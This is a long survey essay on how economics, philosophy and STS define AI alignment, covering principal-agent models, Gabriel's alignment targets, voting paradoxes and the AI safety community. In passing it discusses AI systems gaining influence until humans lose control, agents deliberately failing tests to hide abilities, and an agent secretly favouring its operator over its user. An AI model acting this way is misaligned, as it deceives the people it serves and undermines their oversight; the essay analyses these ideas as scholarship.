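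The two failures can also occur together. The polarisation harms other people regardless of how Mark feels about it, so the first version is probably also a social failure.

Korinek and Balwit explain the difference through *externalities*, effects on other people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. A socially aligned system takes these effects into account but does not have to eliminate them. A system that displaces some workers might be worth using if it creates enough value elsewhere. An AI system that helps one company win customers from another can also be socially aligned, because society allows companies to compete.

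To weigh such effects, economists use a social welfare function, which scores each outcome by how well everyone does. Suppose one version of Mark's model gives three people utilities of 8, 8 and 2, while another gives each of them 5. A utilitarian function adds the utilities and ranks the first version higher, by 18 to 15. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's utility and ranks the second higher, by 5 to 2. Calling the model socially aligned by either standard involves a moral choice about how to weigh each person's utility.

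Korinek and Balwit do not expect society to have a complete ranking, because of known impossibility results on combining preferences. They use a partial ranking, containing only comparisons on which people generally agree. For example, society may rank A above both B and C without ranking B and C against each other. A system violates social alignment if it contradicts one of the agreed rankings, and the definition does not cover cases where there is no agreement. A partial ranking is more realistic than a single human utility function, but it may leave out the disputes where a verdict matters most. If a large part of the public likes a more partisan feed, even Mark's polarising model may not contradict any agreed ranking.

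### Causes of misalignment and what agents want

LaCroix includes the choice of principal in a wider diagnosis, in which misalignment can occur along three axes:

- the *objectives* axis, which concerns how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants;
- the *information* axis, which concerns how well people can observe, understand and check the system;
- the *principals* axis, which concerns how many parties have a stake in the system and how far their values differ.

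Software that forecasts crime can fail on all three axes. It uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests mainly reflect where the police have been. More patrols in a district lead to more arrests, which lead the software to recommend still more patrols. The developers, the police and the residents know different things about this process and may want different things from the software. Progress on one axis can also make problems on another harder to solve. If the developers consult more groups, for example, they may find it harder to write an objective at all.

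In the human case, LaCroix points out that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient because if an orchard owner could see and prove everything his manager did, he could pay her only for hard work, and her wish to take it easy would do no damage. Nor are they necessary, since a manager who wanted exactly what the owner wanted might still spray trees he had promised to a buyer as organic if he had not told her about the promise.

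LaCroix thinks AI is different because an artificial agent has no inherent values, and a conflict can arise simply because nobody can specify its objective completely. This contrast seems less sharp than he suggests. Designers who could foresee everything their system would do could correct the objective, just as a fully informed owner could correct the contract, so missing information contributes to the conflict in both cases. He also places inner alignment on the information axis, but a program that has learned to head for the wrong corner of a maze has the wrong aim even if its developers know it.

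Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, distinguish an agent's alignment from its capability. Alignment concerns the agent's preferences, which assign a number to each combination of an action and a state of the world. Capability consists of the actions the agent can take and the information it has. The designer knows neither the preferences nor the capability, and tries to influence the agent's behaviour by offering rewards that depend on what it reports and does.

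Their general result is a version of the revelation principle from economic theory. It assumes that a system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but cannot pass a test that requires an ability it lacks. Under this condition, anything the designer can achieve with a complicated scheme of messages and rewards is also achievable with a simple one. In the simple scheme, every possible agent does best by reporting its preferences and capability honestly and then following the designer's recommendation. The rewards must also deter an agent from lying first and disobeying afterwards. The result makes it easier to search for a good scheme, but does not guarantee that one exists.

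By this definition, an agent can behave perfectly and still be misaligned. The orchard manager who bought the crop works hard, but she would still prefer to work less. A machine learning engineer who judged her by her output would call her aligned, whereas Bergemann and colleagues would say her incentives compensate for her misalignment. The distinction matters if those incentives might disappear.

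### Loyalty and duties to third parties

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, and it deals with incomplete instructions through *implied authority*. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100, without naming a courier. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 service over a $75 one that seems less reliable. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and may owe the extra $50. These rules help fill gaps in the instruction, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a community's norms to fill gaps in a reward function.

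The duty of loyalty covers conflicts of interest, which most definitions of alignment leave out. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit. The software may be directly aligned with the company, if the company counts as its operator, while the user believes it is working for them. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless does not adequately address this conflict.

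The law also considers third parties, such as the seller, who need to know that the agent is acting for someone else. They can then decide whether to do business with that person, and everyone knows who is responsible if the deal goes wrong. The usual economic model has only a principal and an agent, so it has no place for a duty to inform third parties. Social alignment counts the seller's welfare but doesn't create this duty either, because a system could deceive a seller and still increase total welfare.

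Agency law can supply standards for an AI agent's conduct, but it cannot treat software exactly like a human employee. A human agent agrees to act for the principal and can face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct. Software can do neither, so any penalties have to fall on the people or companies behind it.

### Three assumptions

In most principal-agent models, economists start with a known principal, such as an employer, and study how to motivate the agent. With an AI system, it is often unclear who the principal is. The shopping agent has at least two possible principals, and a crime-forecasting system affects people who never delegated anything to it. Economists can add principals to their models, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each one and justify that choice on grounds outside the theory of delegation.

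A second assumption is that a utility function can represent the principal's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferentism, an approach that combines this assumption with the views that rational agents maximise expected utility and that an aligned system should match its principal's preferences. Korinek and Balwit also caution that people's behaviour may not fit any utility function, because people pursue competing goals whose importance shifts over time. Even consistent preferences may not fit one. Someone might always choose the safer of two jobs, however small the difference, and consider pay only when the jobs are equally safe. If safety and pay can both vary continuously, no utility function can represent this ranking.

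Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the deeper problem that some preferences result from social norms. A worker may prefer to walk around the vase because she expects others to condemn her for breaking it. If so, designers cannot treat her preference as a fixed starting point for working out what is right.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on a continuous utility function, so it does not strictly apply to such people. Its practical warning still applies in a weaker form. A reader without a utility function can still notice that the local news has disappeared, but it is harder to calculate when the system should have stopped.

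The third assumption, that the agent responds to incentives, is the hardest to apply to today's AI systems. "Reward" has different meanings in the economic models. Bergemann and colleagues add a reward to preferences that the agent already has, as an employer adds a bonus to a wage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the reward is the agent's goal. When engineers train a language model, the reward changes the model itself, and the finished model may not act to obtain further reward. Bergemann and colleagues allow that "AI preferences" may be no more than a shorthand for coherent behaviour. Their mathematics requires only that this behaviour remain coherent when the rewards change.

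In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, for example, because they expect to do better even after the fees. They weigh an agent's misalignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and its *reach*, the range of options available to it. They prove that delegating every possible decision is rational only if alignment is nearly perfect. Delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational despite considerable misalignment, if the agent knows more or can do more than the principal.

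They assume that both parties maximise expected utility, but concede that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks, the kind of program behind language models. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that if delegation is difficult with rational, transparent agents, it will be harder with opaque ones. This is a good defence of their warning against delegating everything, but it gives less support to their more hopeful result about particular tasks, because a system with inconsistent preferences may behave well on one task and badly on another that looks very similar.

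### The dispute over agency rents

Economists' models of delegation might show whether advanced AI is dangerous. The argument depends on *agency rents*, the extra that an agent gets because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. If the orchard manager would work hard for 20, but the owner has to offer her 30 because he cannot watch her, the rent is 10.

Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want, and some of them gradually gain influence until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction that agency rents would become enormous. He argued that anyone who expects AI to differ radically from the cases in the large literature on agency has to explain why. Christiano replied that his scenario did not need unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones and later use the resources to gain power,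 so most of the loss would come after the delegated task and outside it. For example, a king's bodyguard could overcharge him, save the money and hire an army, and the rent would measure only the overcharge.

Rents in the literature are typically modest, but the models also typically leave out the kind of accident that worries other safety researchers, in which the principal is unaware of an action with catastrophic consequences. In Russell's example, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model that assumes people know about this option cannot show how likely they are to overlook it. Models in which the agent reasons better than the principal are also rare.

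Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that most agency models assume courts can enforce contracts, which may not be true when the agent is a very powerful AI. This objection is weaker if the "contract" is a metaphor for the goals that developers build into a system. A system with those goals needs no court to make it pursue them, although developers would still have to build in the right ones.

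Hanson answered that every theory rests on assumptions that may be false, and that economists could extend their models to include an unaware principal. Some economists expected to learn little from such models, because the disaster would follow almost directly from the assumption that the principal had overlooked it. Hanson pointed out that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow quite directly from its assumptions, and that it is still useful.

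Hanson is right that critics cannot dismiss the literature just by listing its assumptions. But the models exclude overlooked disasters, so the modest rents they predict are poor evidence that such disasters are unlikely. The models could be more useful for estimating how many resources AI systems might gain while doing ordinary jobs. Developers can copy an AI system cheaply, and competition between copies should lower rents, but rents should be higher for tasks that are hard to monitor. The balance between these effects matters for Christiano's scenario because it affects how much influence the systems could later acquire.

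## Alignment in philosophy as conduct that can be justified

Many philosophers start by asking whose welfare counts and how much. Economists can work out how to motivate an agent once somebody has decided this. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into two questions. The technical question is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values, if any, people ought to encode. Engineers who built a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would have answered the technical question well but chosen bad values.

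Russell proposed letting a machine learn values from what people do. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that this does not avoid the normative question, because somebody still has to choose whose behaviour the machine learns from and whether to leave out sociopaths. Even perfect data would show only what people do, and what they do may be wrong.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel compares six things a system could align with. Suppose a man with a bad back tells an AI assistant, "Get me an appointment with a specialist this week."

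| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what he says | Books the first free specialist, who treats hearts |
| Expressed intentions: what he means | Books a back specialist near his home |
| Revealed preferences: what his behaviour shows he prefers | Books a clinic that readily prescribes strong painkillers, because he has always chosen clinics like that |
| Informed preferences: what he would want if he were rational and informed | Books a more cautious doctor, because he would avoid the pills if he knew how addictive they were |
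| Interests: what is objectively best for him | Books physiotherapy, which he would refuse even if he knew it would help most, and exaggerates his symptoms to get him seen sooner |
| Values: what the assistant morally ought to do | Recommends physiotherapy, lets him decide, and describes his symptoms honestly, because people in worse pain are waiting |

Intentions are a better guide than literal instructions, but they can be foolish or malicious, and a fast system will face choices about which its user has formed no intention. Past behaviour can fill some of those gaps, but it reveals little about emergencies, because people rarely face them. It can also mislead when people have adapted to hardship. If doctors had dismissed this man's pain for years, he might have stopped asking for help, and a system relying on his past behaviour might infer that he didn't want any. *The Ethics of Advanced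 AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

Better information corrects only some of these faults, since a well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others. An assistant that serves the man's interests protects him, but not the other patients in the queue. Gabriel therefore favours alignment with values, which can combine several of the other targets. For example, the assistant can follow the man's wishes about his own treatment and still refuse to lie for him.

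The table also shows that Christiano's phrase "what H wants" could refer to the man's intentions, his revealed preferences or his informed preferences, and he would see a different doctor in each case. The last row is also incomplete, because it describes only one moral view. Another might require the assistant to book physiotherapy even if he didn't want it. Gabriel defines this target as what the agent morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society", so someone still has to choose which moral view applies.

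### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles while people go on disagreeing about how to live, rather than trying to find the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even someone who had found the true theory could not persuade everyone by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different moral beliefs. Building that theory into powerful machines anyway would impose some people's values on others.

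One way to justify a system's conduct to people with different values is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Rights against violence have wide support, but they do not specify which goals a system should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

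Gabriel also cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South and Central America were underrepresented. Much of the apparent consensus may therefore be agreement only on words, and Kirk and colleagues suspect the same of "alignment" itself.

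A second way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might also want it to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Applied worldwide, this last condition would mean that AI had to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned, a standard that few commercial products would meet. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* gives a practical reason for using the veil to choose principles rather than individual outputs: the public can understand and criticise a principle more easily than a dataset of a huge number of separate choices.

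People could also vote on principles after discussing them. Gabriel thinks this can add legitimacy, because a principle may bind people more strongly if they have endorsed it than if someone has merely shown it to be justified.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, turn this approach into a definition. They argue that systems should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process. They reject human intentions and "helpful, honest and harmless" as targets because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. Their more basic objection is that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects.

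Suppose the man with the bad back wants the assistant to exaggerate his symptoms. If it did, it would follow his intentions and help him. But a patient who then had to wait longer could reasonably object, and his request would not justify the exaggeration to her. She has a *claim*, something she can demand as her due, and not merely a preference that conflicts with his. Economists who judge social alignment by total welfare would let a large enough benefit to him outweigh her longer wait. Gabriel and Keeling would instead want a rule for the queue that people could justify to her as well as to him.

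*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on Gabriel's work and defends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients want the last appointment, and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's. A rule that always favours the stronger claim gives the other patient no chance, and if every clinic uses the same software, she may lose everywhere. A weighted lottery would give the patient with the stronger claim a 2/3 chance and the other a 1/3 chance. Somebody would still have to measure how strong each claim is, and few people would want a lottery to decide who gets emergency surgery.

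### The case against preferences

Most methods in machine learning and economics aim to satisfy preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, breaks this preferentist approach into four claims and questions each one.

Preferentists claim that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that some options are too different to rank. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone facing this choice may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 for moving would be enough to make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't be. A utility function therefore cannot represent her preferences. Preferences also depend on reasons. If someone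 trusts people she considers honest, a machine that records whom she trusts, but not what she means by "honest", will predict her badly in new situations.

The next claim is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Its defenders warn that anyone whose preferences have gaps can be exploited. The woman in the example might give up "move, with $100" for "stay", since she cannot rank them, and then give up "stay" for "move, without $100" for the same reason, leaving her $100 worse off. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If that works, gaps in her preferences need not be irrational. Expected utility theory also does not specify which basic preferences are acceptable, so a consistent sadist would count as rational under it.

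Preferentists define alignment with one person as satisfying that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people trade price against quality. It works less well for an assistant that serves someone for years, because preferences change, and the assistant may cause the change. A system rewarded for fulfilling many kinds of request would have an incentive to steer its user towards the easy ones. For example, an AI tutor might persuade a student to ask for simpler problems.

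For several people, the claim is that an aligned system satisfies their combined preferences. Its best support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person maximises expected utility, that the system does too, that all the people have the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

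U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Critics who reject this result must reject at least one of its premises. The earlier objections matter because, if people or machines need not maximise expected utility, the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being each person.

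Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each system with norms that suit its social role, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to help negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. Preferences then become evidence about these norms. On this view, developers who use RLHF have misdescribed their method, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. OpenAI's instruction to raters to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant fits this reading.

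The objections to utility functions are convincing, at least for large and unfamiliar choices. The appeal to roles is less secure because a role can be bad, and the betting firm's chatbot may do everything its role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could object that gamblers' families never agreed to the role's norms, but that objection relies mostly on agreement and little on the role.

### What a voting cycle shows

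Agreement may be hard to reach, and voting can fail to produce a consistent result. Suppose three people vote on how a chatbot should answer when users ask its opinion on abortion.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Summarise both sides | Give an opinion |
| Ben | Summarise both sides | Give an opinion | Refuse |
| Cleo | Give an opinion | Refuse | Summarise both sides |

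Ana and Cleo prefer refusing to summarising, Ana and Ben prefer summarising to giving an opinion, and Ben and Cleo prefer giving an opinion to refusing. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although every voter has a consistent ranking. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the group first votes between refusing and summarising, refusing wins and then loses to giving an opinion. If it first votes between summarising and giving an opinion, summarising wins and then loses to refusing.

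The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. With at least two voters and three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two;
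- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that RLHF with several raters is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that, with three options, gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. In the example, every option gets three points, so there is a tie and no cycle. If Ben now puts giving an opinion first and summarising second, summarising falls to two points, below refusing, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether summarising is better than refusing. RLHF therefore avoids cycles by breaking the second condition.

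Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings and must work for every possible combination of them. If voters also report how strongly they feel, a rule can add up their scores, but someone must then justify comparing Ana's strength of feeling with Ben's. Discussion can also help. Only Cleo puts summarising last, and if she changed her mind about that, majority voting would produce a clear winner. A group can also settle for a partial ranking, as Korinek and Balwit do. The theorem rules out a perfect general method, but it does not show that every collective choice is arbitrary. Gabriel draws a similar view from the economist Amartya Sen, who regards designing such rules as an art.

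### Whether engineers can load any values they like

Gabriel's two questions are easy to tell apart, but he doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that engineers can solve the technical one first and choose the values afterwards. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system maximises its total reward over time, much as a utilitarian maximises total happiness. Other moral theories fit this method less well.

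Designers could try to protect a right, such as the right not to have one's private messages read, by subtracting 1,000 points whenever the system violates it. But the system would still violate the right for a benefit worth 1,001 points. A larger penalty only raises the benefit needed to outweigh it, and many people who believe in rights think they should not be traded off in this way. Designers can instead try to impose a strict limit, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods require them to specify the limit fully in advance, and that the system then respects it only approximately.

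Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a different difficulty with promises. A standard reward function scores each moment separately. Returning a book on Friday earns the same score whether or not the system promised to return it on Thursday, unless engineers have included the promise in the system's record of the situation.

The objection to the simple thesis was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Gabriel thought that most systems of the time could not follow some moral theories, because following them requires an agent to understand and test reasons. Language models can now write out reasons and compare them, which widens the choice of values. But developers who use RLHF still turn judgements into scores, so the choice is still limited.

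LaCroix also objects that recognising a normative part of the problem gives nobody a way to decide which values to use. This is true of the distinction alone, though Gabriel proposes procedures for deciding. The distinction still helps to find out what went wrong. When a system reads someone's private messages, its designers may have decided that privacy did not matter, or they may have used a method that could not protect it.

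### All-things-considered alignment

Even complete moral agreement might not be enough. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into every AI agent. The Jones family sends one of these agents to do the weekly shopping, but it goes off to build wells and never returns because, according to the theory, it should help those in greatest need before running errands for comfortable families.

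Baum calls a system aligned "all-things-considered" if it succeeds by every kind of standard that might conflict, above all safety, ethics, law and effectiveness at its task. When kindness conflicts with honesty, both standards are moral, but in the Jones family's case morality conflicts with another kind of standard, the family's reasonable expectation that an agent will do the job they gave it.

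A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Baum defines safety as robustness against harmful malfunctions. By this definition, a system that terrorists use to attack a country's infrastructure is safe if it works as they intended. That is an odd use of the word, but it separates malfunction from misuse, which need different remedies. Better engineering could prevent a system from accidentally causing a blackout, but it would only help terrorists who wanted to cause one.

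The longer list makes it harder for a company to call a product aligned merely because it passes one kind of test. It does not settle what to do when the tests disagree, and Baum acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether there is any overall "ought". Someone could also object that a correct moral theory would already take the law, the risk of accidents and the family's expectations into account. If so, the Jones story is a reason to doubt the imagined theory rather than to add standards.

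### What philosophers take for granted

All of these proposals rely on a standard independent of what any particular principal wants. Without one, nobody could say that the man with the bad back was wrong to want the assistant to lie. Gabriel's standard is less independent than it appears, because he accepts that in practice developers can align a system only with people's beliefs about value. Whole societies have accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. But if fair agreement makes a principle right, it is hard to explain how a fair agreement could be mistaken. If something else makes it right, people who reject that basis can complain that others are imposing it on them.

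Many of these philosophers also treat the people a system affects as claimants who can give and assess reasons. *Societal and technological progress* rejects what it calls the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and argues that cultures evolve at least partly by means other than rational conversation. Even foragers often follow practices that work without knowing why, so people may be no better at explaining the norms of a complex modern society. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects debate to produce a shared morality. Gabriel requires less agreement, since he asks people to agree only on principles for AI and lets them keep their different reasons.

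Infants, animals and future generations cannot take part in debate, so others must speak for them. AI systems might represent people who are absent. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal by Levine and colleagues for a system to anticipate the objections of those it affects. It also reports that simulations with language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted actual discussion with the people affected, and simulating a patient's agreement to wait longer does not give the real patient's consent.

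Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, give a good reason to start on the justification before engineers start work, since designers have more options then, including not building the system. But people cannot settle the whole justification in advance if, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues, a general principle does not determine how it should be applied. "Describe the patient's symptoms honestly" does not settle whether the assistant should describe his pain on an average day or on his worst one. Even if a public body had approved the principle years earlier, the assistant would still have to make that judgement when booking.

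### Whether a fair process only moves the disagreement

People who cannot agree on values may also disagree about what counts as a fair process for choosing them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether a model should represent average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. Each answer favours some people over others. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that the current methods of crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions give neither enough reason to think a controversial output is right nor enough political legitimacy to impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

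Defenders of fair process can reply that moving a disagreement may make it easier to live with. People who will never agree about abortion often accept the result of the same election, and the losers can try again at the next one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people should find it far easier to agree on some norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Groups need not agree on a system that hardly affects outsiders, because each can run its own. Where a system does affect outsiders, the parties may still agree on minimal safety standards. Anyone who objects that no process is neutral still has to choose values somehow, and usually leaves the choice to whoever builds the system.

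This reply works best when people accept one another as participants and is much weaker when they disagree about who should take part, because a vote cannot choose the group that decides who may vote in it. The reply also depends on how the process runs. A company could consult the public but choose the questions and participants itself and ignore the answers it disliked, and the resulting principles might read exactly like those from a fair process.

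## Alignment in STS as the work of people and institutions

Two companies could publish the same list of principles after very different consultations, so someone would have to study the companies themselves to find out which one listened to the public. STS scholars approach alignment in general this way, by studying the firms that build a model, the people who rate its answers, the organisations that buy it, the rules they all work under and the people it affects.

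Suppose a city's housing office puts a chatbot on its website. For the first year, tenants who doubt an answer can phone staff. The office then closes the phone line to save money. The model, including any objective it has, is unchanged, so raters would score its answers as before. But a tenant who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal can no longer check it with staff and may lose their home. An STS scholar, who would count the office and its phone line as part of the system, would say the system has become less well aligned with tenants.

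A drawback of studying the whole arrangement is that calling it misaligned does not settle who should act. The company that made the model, the manager who closed the phone line and the council that cut the budget all contributed to the tenant's loss, so someone still has to trace who decided what.

### A community and its ways of knowing

An *epistemic culture* is a group's shared way of producing knowledge, including its vocabulary, the texts its members have read and the kinds of evidence they accept. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) use the idea to study people who work on AI safety. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. Its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, from longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future,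 and from the study of threats to humanity's survival.

The study analyses four parts of the community's work: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, a method in which researchers observe a group's activities. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed's team started with the fund and wanted to know how outsiders entered such a close-knit group.

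They found that the activities support one another. Forecasts of rapid progress give people a reason to do safety research and help recruit them. On the Alignment Forum, moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute, so the site works rather like a journal. Prize competitions attract people from elsewhere in AI, though Ahmed thinks they matter less than the other activities. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report these details from a talk Ahmed gave at Stanford in November 2023.

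In Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed says that many members of the community studied computer science, statistics, mathematics or physics, that some are philosophers, and that a few books became a canon. Not everyone involved shares the community's beliefs. Some computer science professors took money from the Future Fund to do research instead of teaching for a term, without looking into the ideas behind the grant. Other people told Ahmed that they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

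Shared forums, books and funders help explain how alignment researchers could work together without an agreed definition. Ahmed also presented research on the daily work of alignment researchers, which found no consensus on how to measure progress. One would expect this if belonging to the community had taken the place of a common standard.

The study explains how beliefs about AI spread, which doesn't settle whether they are true, since physicists also have standard textbooks, selective journals and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers often contrasted with AI safety, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually inward-looking. The special journal issue in which their paper appeared would make an interesting comparison, because one of its editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled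 to get published elsewhere and that the contributors reviewed one another's work.

### Competing pictures of the future

STS scholars also study the futures that people expect technology to bring. Sheila Jasanoff defines *sociotechnical imaginaries* as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think advances in science and technology can achieve. Such visions can influence what governments fund and which rules they consider.

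*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts, one each by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is critical of the AI industry.

| Text | Expected or desired future | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | A misaligned superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Halt or strictly limit development through international agreement |
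| Andreessen, 2023 | Technology brings growth and abundance | Build faster and resist regulation |
| DAIR, 2022 | Technology serves marginalised communities | Develop it with those communities and refuse harmful systems, even feasible ones |

People who accept MIRI's picture see alignment as a problem that humanity has to solve before it builds a superintelligence, while those who accept DAIR's first ask whether a community wants the system at all, and consider how to align it only if the answer is yes.

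The comparison helps identify such assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about policy, because Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse one text for each group and do not trace any of them to a particular law. MIRI's text also fits Jasanoff's definition awkwardly, because it mostly describes a future that MIRI wants to prevent. Oldenburg and Papyshev fault some critical scholars, whose work is closer to their own, for implying that AI's harms run so deep that regulation is futile.

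### Where the demand for alignment came from

Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, ask why people came to think that AI ought to be aligned in the first place. They distinguish four senses of the word in discussions of language models:

- a fairly technical sense, which comes from modelling sequences such as text;
- a sense that concerns how people judge a model's outputs after pre-training;
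- a sense in which developers use further training to introduce values from outside and manage undesired behaviour;
- a sense from philosophical discussions of existential risk, where the stakes are extreme.

They trace the demand for alignment to a gap between two kinds of norm. A model learns an "is" normativity, in which statistical patterns in text set the standard. The people who use it have an "ought" normativity, a view of how it should behave in their setting. For example, if most of the housing advice in a model's training text came from landlords, the model might treat the landlord's side of a dispute as the normal one. The housing office needs advice that is fair to tenants, and getting better at predicting the same text would not make the model provide it. Developers try to close the gap by deciding which behaviours they don't want and training the model to avoid them.

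Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that the ethics of alignment is mainly about control. They think this focus weakens people's capacity to make more substantive ethical judgements and to decide politically how to live with AI. The housing office, for example, could spend months making its chatbot accurate and polite without asking tenants whether they would rather keep the phone line.

That could easily happen, but people can work on controlling a model and still debate the politics of its use. A council that votes to keep the chatbot out of eviction cases needs some way to make it stay out. The charge would be more convincing with an example of officials dropping a political debate because engineers offered to adjust the model.

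### On whose terms

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar made a similar case at the Stanford workshop. According to Valenzuela and Harding, he argued that the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" is to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

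At the same workshop, Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical reason to care about who is left out. His theorem with Zhuang, about rewards that leave out something a person cares about, also applies when each thing matters to a different person. Suppose one group of a website's users wants only videos, *x*, and has utility ln *x*, while another wants only local news, *y*, and has utility ln *y*. The site has ten units of space and starts with an even split. A system that serves only the first group will keep replacing news with videos. When it has cut the news from 5 units to 0.01, the first group's utility has risen from 1.61 to 2.30. The second group's has fallen from 1.61 to −4.61, so that group is much worse off than it would have been without the system.

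Audience members wondered how well the proof applies to real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If many of the videos were local news reports, for instance, the second group would lose much less.

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues give a sociotechnical critique of the three goals that Anthropic made popular. They began this critique in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), which covers training on feedback from people and from AI. They find shortcomings in all three goals, and tensions and contradictions among them. They also argue that training on such feedback has significant limits in capturing the complexities of human ethics and in making AI safer.

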